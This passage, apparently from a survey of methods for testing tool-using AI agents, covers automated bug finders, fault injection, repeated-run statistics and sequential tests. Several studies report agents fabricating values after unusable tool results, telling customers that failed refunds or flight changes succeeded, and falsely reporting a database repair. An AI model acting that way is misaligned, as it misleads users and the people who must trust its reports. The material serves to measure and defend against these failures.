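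The researchers tested one feature at a time in five agents for email, files and questions about staff policy. Human reviewers confirmed 164 of the 179 bugs (92%) that SpecOps reported in 99 tests. They found 26 more bugs in the same recordings, so SpecOps caught 86% of the bugs that appeared on screen. This figure excludes bugs that one run of each feature didn't trigger.

A test cost about $0.73 on average and took less than eight minutes. The average cost ranged from $0.20 for the staff chatbot to $1.58 for Self-Operating Computer, which works through long series of screenshots. All 99 tests cost around $72, or $0.44 per confirmed bug, excluding the cost of paying people to read the reports.

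Two general approaches did far worse. Scripts written in advance by a language model delivered the request to the agent in only half the tests, and they reported 13 real bugs and 58 false ones. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, reported no bugs. When the file agent under test failed to back up a folder, AutoGPT treated the failure as a problem to solve and tried to copy the files itself.

Of the methods that send requests to an agent, SpecOps has the best chance of catching the mug refund error. To catch it, the investigator has to open the payment service's website, where it will find a refund of $0.25 instead of the requested $25. A judge that reads only the chat will miss the error because the customer seems satisfied there.

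### Generating programs instead of requests

Agents also depend on frameworks such as LangChain, and ordinary requests rarely reach the edge cases in that code. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) generates small Python programs that use a framework directly. Like HarnessTester, it therefore tests the code around the model rather than the model's choices.

A random program would usually break the framework's strict rules about types and required fields, and the error would reveal nothing. LogicHunter therefore collects each function's declared rules, its documentation, and examples of its use in real projects. A language model uses these to write a working program, then writes variants with unusual but permitted inputs and adds checks on what the function should do. One generated test gives a LangChain function a model response that contains calls to different tools, and checks that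 the function returns the call to the requested tool.

These checks can also be wrong, because a model guessed them from the documentation. When two developers examined 1,000 different failures from such generated programs, only 28 were real bugs in the frameworks. With so few real bugs, even a careful judge could raise more false alarms than there are bugs. If it wrongly accepted 5% of the other 972 failures, it would raise about 49 false alarms.

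LogicHunter uses an agent to classify each failure under one of six explanations. The agent can read the documentation, inspect the source code and run experiments before it decides. Three of the explanations count as bugs: a fault in the code, behaviour that contradicts the documentation, and loss or corruption of data. The others are misuse of the function, an inconvenient design, and a crash on an input that the documentation doesn't cover. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four independent sessions all classify the failure as one.

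In the labelled sample, about 91% of the failures that this judge called bugs were real bugs, compared with 29% for the best judge that couldn't investigate. Because the sample contains only 28 bugs, the 91% is calculated from at most about 30 reported bugs per run. The findings in live projects are better evidence. LogicHunter found 40 new bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

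The strict definition of a bug keeps the reports useful, but it excludes failures that matter when testing agents. LogicHunter avoids inputs that break a function's rules, and its judge might well classify a crash like the one caused by CrewAI's missing `coworker` argument as misuse.

### Comparing the results

| Method | What it generates | What counts as a failure | Faults found | False alarms | Cost |
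|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz, errors | Requests that lead to a value known to break the tool | The tool returns an error | 41 distinct errors | None, by definition | 3,297 requests |
| ToolFuzz, wrong answers | Groups of synonymous requests | Calls and results differ, and the answer is implausible | 622 requests with wrong answers | 534 | 2,521 requests |
| TAI3 | Requests for each class of parameter values | The agent departs from the user's intention | Errors in 55–74% of classes with GPT-4o-mini | Not reported | Up to five requests per class |
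| ToolSmith | Requests with data from the live service | An error, a wrong result or a missing change | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SpecOps | Complete tasks with emails, files or other data | A judge finds harmful or misreported behaviour | 164 bugs | 15 | About $0.73 per test |
| LogicHunter | Python programs that use a framework | Four judging sessions agree on a bug | 40 new bugs, 30 confirmed | About 9% of alarms in a labelled sample | Four judging sessions per reported bug |

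The faults column mixes units. ToolFuzz counts requests in one row and distinct errors in another, TAI3 counts classes of input, and SpecOps counts problems seen during a test, so one weakness in an agent may appear several times. Only the LogicHunter figure includes confirmation by the code's developers.

The false alarms are easier to compare, because somebody has to spend time checking each one. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, a developer would spend about 19 minutes for each wrong answer found at ToolFuzz's false-alarm rate, and about 11 minutes for each bug found at SpecOps's. At most salaries, that time costs more than the 73 cents for running the test.

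## What do tests with deliberately faulty tools show?

Fault injection changes how a tool behaves, whereas generated requests change only what the user asks. The tester gives the agent an ordinary request and deliberately makes a tool fail or return false information, to see what the agent does. A payment service might lose a response once in ten thousand calls, but a tester can cause that loss in every run.

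Testers usually introduce the fault between the agent and the tool. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes interceptors at this boundary that return an error instead of a result, delay a response by about 15 seconds, change its content or redirect the call to a different tool. The agent's code stays the same. For the mug shop, the main types of fault would look like this.

| Injected fault | What the shop's agent receives | What is true |
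|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | An error message, or no answer | The refund may or may not have gone through |
| Missing or noisy data | An order without a price, or one buried among irrelevant records | The order has a price |
| False value | A price of 35 dollars | The mug cost 25 dollars |
| Write without effect | "Success" | No refund exists |

When a tool call times out, the tool may have done its work before the response was lost, so an agent that tries again could pay a customer twice. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) injects this fault by letting the service commit the change and generate a response, which the test harness then drops. The test judges the outcome from the service's stored records because the agent's final message may report a failure that never happened.

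### Failures that look like successes

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests what a model does when it calls the right tool correctly but gets nothing usable back. Its 1,024 items cover 16 invented company systems, such as banking and stock control. Each item requires one exact value, and every retry returns the same useless result. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 items where the tool's description covers the requested value. The model was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

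A reply counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the result did not support, or if it withheld the value for an invented reason.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired information | ok | 18.6% |
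| Garbled text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The model reported every failure that came with an error status. When the status was "ok", about 19% of its replies were dishonest. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes replies that gave "[REDACTED]" or a string of symbols as the account balance, which a customer would notice. An invented balance such as $4,182.30 is much worse, but the headline rates count both as fabrications.

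The researchers then told the model in the prompt to write one line before answering, stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED, and gave it a short list of what counts as a failure. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. When the prompt told the model to check the result but gave it no named way to report failure, 4.5% to 6.5% of replies were still dishonest. The line also works as a detector that a few characters of code can read. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its reply was honest more than 99% of the time. Nearly half of the replies that omitted the line contained fabrications, so a harness could reject any reply without it.

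Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction leads a model to reject a good result.

### Plausible false values

A false value shows fewer signs of error than a garbled one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured how often 14 models pass on false values. The researchers altered the results of a web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that does arithmetic. In the search test, they replaced the right answer with one that was outdated or easily confused with it, such as a former German chancellor for the current one.

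| Altered tool | Answers with the false value | The same, on questions the model gets right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying. A model that can't name the current chancellor has little choice but to rely on the search results, and developers generally want it to. But all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several still switched to Albert II after receiving the altered results. A second search would probably not have helped, because the researchers had set one false answer for each question.

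In runs where two Qwen models gave the wrong result of a calculation, their written reasoning still mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and often contained the correct number. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value included a warning to the user.

Models seem much more likely to adopt a wrong number from a tool than from a user. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculations when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the same calculations appeared in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the models could call tools, so the source may not explain the whole difference. Instructing models to verify conflicting results with further calls reduced adoption slightly, from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked.

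### Missing data, and tasks without an answer

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed different stages of a tool call to find the weakest one. It tested seven models on 16 simulated tools, with 15,456 test instances in total. The models succeeded 97.9% of the time with nothing disturbed, 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions, and 45.5% with disturbed tool results.

Missing data reduced success the most, to 14.2%. This is partly due to the benchmark's scoring, which still required the original answer, so an agent that correctly said the data was missing would apparently fail. A reviewer examined 60 of these instances and judged that a person could recover the answer, at least partly, in 41. These included all 20 instances at the light setting but only 7 of 20 at the heaviest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the low score is not an artefact of unrecoverable tasks,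 which is fair for the light setting but not for the heaviest.

### Had the agent already seen the correct record?

A high adoption rate could mean that agents ignored evidence or that they never received it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded what each agent had read, and when. They built the benchmark on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

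An agent adopts a fault if it treats the false statement as true at least once, in a message, a tool call or a handoff to another agent. An agent that uses the false value only to check it has not adopted the fault. After the fault, the first use is the first message, call or handoff that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong.

Counterevidence is valid if it meets five conditions. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same order or reservation, and refer to the same state or request. It must also be independent of the injected fault and, together with what the agent already knows, be enough to contradict the false statement. If T_E is the step at which the agent has received all of this evidence and T_S is the step of first use, there are three possibilities:

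- before: T_E < T_S
- late: T_S < T_E < ∞
- absent: T_E = ∞

In the airline example, a customer asks the agent to change a flight. The tool returns "success", but the injected fault has blocked the update, so the reservation is unchanged. In run A, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then reads the reservation. In run B, it reads the unchanged reservation before making the same claim. Both runs adopt the fault and would count equally in an adoption rate, even though only the agent in run B had already read the record that contradicted its claim.

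He and colleagues used four types of fault, with 30 cases each. They included a case only after confirming that an agent could get the counterevidence through ordinary tool calls before first use. The table covers each model's first run of each case.

| Fault | False statement | What contradicts it | Evidence came before first use | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | The return flight is on an earlier date | The date of the outbound flight, in the same result | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
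| PaySource | The customer paid by another method | The payment's identifier, in the same result | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | The customer ordered a different version of an item | The shop's product record, once matched to the item | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | The reservation has changed | The reservation, read again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption count for ItemOption leaves out some control cases, so its total is smaller.

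The five agent configurations differed only in the model and its settings. DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna attempted the cases up to three times, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted them once. Each model attempted a task with faulty tools only if it had solved that task with working tools. This produced 1,191 runs.

The result for ReturnDate is the clearest sign of agents disregarding evidence. In every run, the agent adopted a return date that conflicted with the outbound date in the same tool result. But the evidence was easy to overlook, because the agent had to compare two dates it had no particular reason to doubt.

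In WriteEffect, 101 runs adopted the fault, and 57 of them never received the counterevidence. The other 44 did, but in 27 of those it arrived after the agent had first used the faulty result. Only the remaining 17 runs support a claim that agents rely on a reported success despite having received a record that contradicts it.

An adoption rate without timing shows that a false statement spread into what the agent said or did, but not whether the agent had evidence against the statement or would have ignored such evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the WriteEffect fault in 100% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs. Terra saw it in 22 of 25 runs, but in 20 of those it had already told the customer the false statement. A developer would want DeepSeek-V4-Pro to start checking the reservation and Terra to check it sooner.

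When agents saw the unchanged reservation first, they adopted the fault in 17 of 57 runs. When they saw it late or never, they adopted the fault in all 84 runs. This comparison is only suggestive, because more than half of the 57 runs came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which always reread the reservation in time and adopted the fault only once. In a paired experiment that gives firmer evidence, He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation and reran 115 cases. The number of runs in which agents saw the reservation before first use fell from 54 to zero, and adoptions rose from 76 to 115.

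A test of the final message alone might miss that the customer had heard a false claim, because in 26 of the 27 late runs the agent no longer stood by the claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs with early evidence, the agent still maintained it. The timing also varied between repeats, and 11 of the 89 combinations of case and model with repeated runs changed category from one run to the next.

Assigning runs to these categories takes careful reading. The benchmark's automatic labels agreed with human reviewers on adoption in 111 of 120 runs and on timing in 66 of 70. General-purpose methods for analysing traces did worse, and the best of them on the full sample pinpointed the first faulty use in only 45 of 88 runs.

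### Reading the record back

An agent that reads a record after changing it can catch a write that had no effect, and its trace then contains the evidence a test needs. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents outdated experience of a tool. Of the 184 runs in which the agent wrote data the old way and did not read it back, 183 failed. Of the 97 in which it made the same mistake but read the record back, 94 succeeded. The agents chose whether to check, so the runs with a check may have differed in other ways, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

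Reading back also prevents duplicate actions after a timeout. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put the check into a wrapper, the code around the tool. After an unclear response, the wrapper checks whether the action has already taken effect. It reports success if so, and otherwise repeats the call with the same idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the state is still unclear, the wrapper waits and checks again.

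The researchers tested this in 300 runs of two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault level, the results were as follows.

| Task | Success without the check | Success with it | Runs with duplicate actions without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer and send one welcome message | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison is biased toward the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each percentage also comes from only 25 runs with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The success measure is lenient, since an agent with a perfect score still repeated some action in a fifth of its runs.

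In a separate comparison, an agent that checked its results but never retried succeeded slightly more often than one that also retried when necessary (about 80% against 72%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check. The main drawback is that somebody has to write a check for each kind of action and decide what a complete result looks like. For example, a check that an invoice exists would pass an invoice with no amount.

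A single check can also come at the wrong moment. Some services take a while to show a change, so a record read too early still looks unchanged. An early check can also make a failed repair look successful. In a test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test write that succeeded before the fault returned, and reported the fault as repaired. A later check of the database caught all 11 false reports.

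### Checking results against each other

Reading back doesn't help with a search or a count, because neither changes anything. A harness can instead use invariants, rules that the results of a working tool must satisfy. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, which applies such rules to every tool result. This is the kind of metamorphic testing described earlier, except that it runs while the agent works.

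Suppose the shop received 300 orders in May and the agent asks how many of them it refunded. The tool doesn't recognise the name of the refund filter, ignores it and returns 300. Nothing in that response looks wrong. SilentGuard sends two further queries and tests whether

N(May and refunded) + N(May and not refunded) = N(May)

If the tool ignores the filter, all three counts are 300, so the two that should add up to the third do not. The harness then repeats the original call once. If the result fails the check again, the harness withholds the number and reports to the agent that it could not be verified. SilentGuard also learns other rules from earlier correct results. These rules can be wrong, so a result that breaks one only triggers a warning.

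Dip and colleagues tested this on counting tasks, using tool faults that never produce an error. The table gives averages for seven models with openly available weights.

| What happens when a result fails the check | Wrong answers with faulty tools | Correct answers with working tools |
|---|---|---|
| There is no check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The model gets a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The model gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
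| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had almost no effect, which fits the earlier finding that models can notice a conflict and still pass on the false value. Letting models give no answer helped some far more than others, and the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. For three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the number reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

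When tools are faulty, an agent with SilentGuard usually gives the user no number. The share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% with SilentGuard, and nearly all the rest became "cannot be determined". If a quarter of calls were faulty, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of its answers wrong, compared with 90% and 24.6% for an unprotected agent. A shop that answers questions about refunds might prefer the protected agent, but someone who needs only a rough count might not.

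The check also misses faults that satisfy its equation. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Dip and colleagues tried a version that repairs a suspicious count using another method. It recovered more correct counts, but 49 of its repairs were wrong but labelled as verified, which is arguably worse than having no check.

Sending every call twice worked better than SilentGuard on faults that occur only once, with 60.4% task success against 47.6% on a benchmark of longer tasks. But it did not help with lasting faults, and it caused an average of more than two duplicate bookings, payments or messages per run.

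### Do live services fail in these ways?

Testers choose the faults they inject, so the results depend on their choices. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took their categories of disturbance from logs of real interactions, then optimised the prompt that generates the disturbances to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while leaving each task solvable. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Optimising for damage is useful for finding weaknesses, but the measured drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary faults in a web service. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) injects faults into tasks on the code platform GitLab, but states that these are not necessarily errors GitLab produces.

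In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by seniority and company size. It returned 28,417 people for the seniority "vp", but no people and no error for "vice_president". It also gave no error when the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit.

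Whether a wrong value produced an error depended on where the vendor had stated the rule. All 111 wrong values led to an error when the schema listed the allowed values or format, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the description mentioned them. The first result is weak evidence of how the vendors' services behave, because Monid, the intermediary through which the researchers reached them, rejected 110 of the 111 requests itself. The silent failures matter more for agents, and they did come from the vendors' own services. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

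Dip and colleagues independently found the same behaviour. Of 15 public research services, 11 gave a normal-looking response to at least one plausible mistake, and one of the counts returned was 691 times too large. Most of the other faults in their benchmark have not been confirmed in this way. Write operations that have no effect also occur in practice, as in some of the bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues collected.

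Li and colleagues point out that AgentNoiseBench's five types of tool noise don't include a tool ignoring a filter. A tool simulated from its documentation is unlikely to show this failure either, but agents can easily trigger it. The description of one filter gave a single example of its roughly 18 accepted values, and in all 88 attempts across 12 models, the model chose a value that the service didn't recognise. After the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

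None of these studies measures how often faults occur in everyday use, so an adoption rate alone doesn't show how many answers would be wrong. If one search in 1,000 returned a plausible false value and an agent adopted 68% of those values, about seven answers in 10,000 would be wrong for this reason. If one search in 20 returned such a value, about 340 in 10,000 would be wrong.

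## How many runs are needed to detect a change in behaviour?

Suppose the shop's developers rewrite the agent's prompt, and a refund test that passed yesterday fails today. The new prompt may be worse, or the old agent may also have failed one time in ten without anyone running the test often enough to notice. Telling these apart takes repeated runs, which cost money, so it helps to know which parts of an agent's behaviour vary and how many runs it takes to answer a given question.

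### What stays the same from run to run

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces. Yagubyan simulated the ten tools to return the same result for the same call every time, so any variation came from the model. The models are now old, and all ran only at the usual default randomness setting.

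Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of the same task in two ways. Tool sequence similarity looks only at the names of the tools, in order:

similarity = 1 − (edits that turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one tool name. If one run looks up an order and refunds it, and another also checks the refund policy in between, they differ by one edit and the longer run has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step, dividing the number of argument values the calls share by the number of distinct values in either. Two refund calls for order 1182, one with the amount 25 and one with 2500, share one value out of three and score 0.33.

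| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Identical final messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.69 | Under 5% |

Vague requests made the arguments less consistent (0.52, against 0.72 for clear requests). Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

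Models that used the same sequence of tools each time they ran a task tended to get it right. When the similarity between sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Part of this link comes from the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool. Argument consistency had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. That is reasonable for search words or email text, but not for the amount of a refund, and the measure weights variation in all of these equally.

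A test can therefore usually check which tools ran and whether values such as order numbers and amounts match exactly, but an exact match on the final message will nearly always fail. The test also needs to allow some variation in the order of tools, since even the most consistent models averaged 1.6 different sequences per task. Neither measure would reveal the mug error, since an agent that sent 25 in every run would score a perfect 1.0 on both.

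### Flaky tests and steady totals

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In ordinary software they treat this as a defect in the test and repair it. Huo and colleagues point out that with agents, a failure may come from a real fault, chance, the environment or a mixture of these, and current frameworks do little to help developers replay the random parts.

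Repeated runs of the same test often give different results. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times. Of its 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each, and outcomes varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. These rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since the least steady model varied on only 25% of the larger set from which the 50 were drawn.

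Total scores vary less between runs than the results of single tests. The overall quality score in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100, although half the test points were flaky. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, found standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 points over three runs, and the ranking of the models did not change. Gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, so a steady total is weak evidence that any one task, such as a refund, works every time.

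Even an agent's total score across many tasks can vary enough to mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve configurations of coding agents on a set of 500 tasks, with ten passes through the set for each configuration, or 60,000 runs in all. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A two-point gain after a single pass may therefore be due to chance.

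In one pair of runs with the randomness setting at zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

### Eight successes in a row

If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that eight in a row succeed is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. This matters to a shop whose agent handles the same kind of request all day. The measure pass^k is the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues credit it to the makers of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks described earlier. With N tasks, m runs of each and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

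pass^k = (1/N) · Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with nine successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 36/45, or 0.80. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

The calculation has to start with individual tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but has a pass^8 of 0.90. The second agent's failures are much easier to manage, because its developers can find the one broken task and repair it or hand it to a person.

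In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times per model, with a fresh copy of the data for each attempt. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so most of its successes came from tasks it almost always completes. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.37% of single attempts, only nine points fewer, but completed just 17.60% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B completed 10.93% of the tasks every time and 89.35% at least once, so a developer who reran each failing test until it passed would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

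### The arithmetic of a comparison

Thirty runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5%. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 30 runs without a failure is (1 − f)³⁰, which equals 5% when f is about 9.5%. When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose the old version succeeds 95% of the time and the developer wants to notice a fall to 85%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has got worse (a one-sided 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (80% power). With p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates, the usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is

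n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. For this example, n is 6.18 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 110 runs per version. Detecting a smaller change takes far more runs.

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 340 |
| 85% | About 110 |
| 75% | About 37 |
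| 50% | About 10 |

With ten runs, a version whose pass rate has fallen from 95% to 85% still passes all ten about 20% of the time, while an unchanged version fails at least once about 40% of the time. Three runs, the number used for each majority vote in the workflow mutation study, can reveal only drastic changes.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker one appeared better 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, more than all the differences between configurations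 combined.

The formulas assume that runs are independent and that the chance of success stays the same, but both assumptions can fail. A provider may return cached responses, in which case 30 runs provide much less information than 30 independent runs. One run may leave a refund in the test database that affects the next run. The provider may also update the model halfway through, so that the old version of the agent is tested on one model and the new version on another. Resetting the data before each run helps with leftover changes, and alternating between the two versions helps with model updates. The formulas also assume that each run is judged correctly, which the next section examines.

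Pooling different tasks breaks the assumption of a constant success rate, though here the simple formula overestimates the number of runs needed. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small agent attempted 128 coding tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. For a session of 512 runs, the formula for independent runs with one common success rate gives a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points. The measured value was only 1.01 points, because tasks that always fail add no noise. The variance was therefore about a third of what the formula predicts, so a comparison on these same tasks would need about a third as many runs.

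When both versions attempt the same tasks, a paired test also makes better use of the data. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose status changed. Suppose seven tasks go from always solved to sometimes failed, and one goes the other way. If the two versions were equally reliable, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and seven or more of the eight tasks would get worse only 3.5% of the time.

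### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A developer with a budget for 110 runs may not need all of them if the new version fails five of the first six. *AgentAssay*, a framework by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, builds its verdicts around such early stopping. It adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. If the required success rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs is rated inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval, about 79% to 96%, includes 85%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85% and the agent passes.

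For comparing versions, the rule mentioned earlier also requires the drop to reach a chosen minimum size. This requirement reduces the chance of detecting a regression by more than the paper's power calculation allows for. If the developer sets the minimum at ten points and the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half the time, so the rule will detect the regression in about 50% of cases instead of the intended 80%. Developers can avoid this by setting the minimum well below the size of drop they want to detect.

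The early stopping comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It weighs two hypotheses: that the success rate is still θ, or that it has fallen to θ − δ. After s successes and f failures, the evidence is

Λ = s · ln((θ − δ)/θ) + f · ln((1 − θ + δ)/(1 − θ))

With α for the accepted chance of a false alarm and β for the chance of missing a real fall, the rule after each run is:

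- pass if Λ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))
- fail if Λ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)
- otherwise, run the agent again

To detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%, with α at 5% and β at 20%, each success lowers the log-likelihood ratio Λ by 0.111 and each failure raises it by 1.099. The agent passes if Λ falls to −1.558 and fails if it rises to 2.773. It therefore passes if the first 15 runs all succeed, and fails if three of the first seven runs fail. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 27 runs on average, whether the rate is still 95% or has fallen to 85%. It takes longer if the true rate is between the two, so developers usually set a maximum. Bhardwaj suggests 30 runs for routine checks, with a person reviewing any inconclusive results.

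The sequential test needs 27 runs rather than 110 partly because it treats the old version's 95% rate as known, while the comparison had to estimate it. A test with a fixed number of runs against a known 95% needs about 44. Stopping early therefore reduces the number of runs by around 40%, from 44 to 27. The reduction from 110 to 44 comes from having measured the old version well beforehand.

Bhardwaj reports a larger saving. Across four models and three kinds of task, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, which cut the average cost of a check by 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064. But every run passed, so 22 is the number of straight successes the test needs to clear an agent. Because the success rate never fell, the experiment could not show whether the test would detect a fall, which is why the results table lists a detection power of zero for both methods.

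AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints", sets of 14 numbers that summarise features of a trace such as its tools, length, errors and cost. Bhardwaj reports that this detected behavioural changes with 86% power. However, the paper describes no deliberate change between the runs it compared, so some or all of those detections may be false alarms. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation. The headline saving of 100% comes from reusing stored traces, which can't work for a new version of an agent because it has none yet. The sequential test is sound and well worth using, but its 78% saving is a best case.

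Stopping early is valid only with a rule designed for it. A developer who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every run and stops at the first alarming result will get a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes, a method that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below the chosen limit however often the developer checks the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that stopping decisions become unreliable if the order of the test items is not random or the model changes during the evaluation. If the easy requests come first, the agent may pass before it is tested on a hard one.

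### More tasks or more repeats?

With a fixed number of runs, each repeat of a task takes the place of another task, which gives a less precise estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks in general. In the coding tasks in *Contain, Conform, Compare*, about a third of the variance came from repeats of the same task and two thirds from differences between tasks. The table applies those proportions to three ways of dividing 512 runs between tasks and repeats.

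| Plan | Standard error of the estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 32 tasks, 16 runs each | 5.8 points |
| 128 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.0 points |
| 512 tasks, 1 run each | 1.7 points |

More tasks are clearly better than more repeats for this purpose. Repeats are more useful when the developer compares two versions on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out. They are also the only way to find out which tests are flaky. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score for a fifth of the cost, but the developer would have to repeat some tasks to know whether the runs agree.

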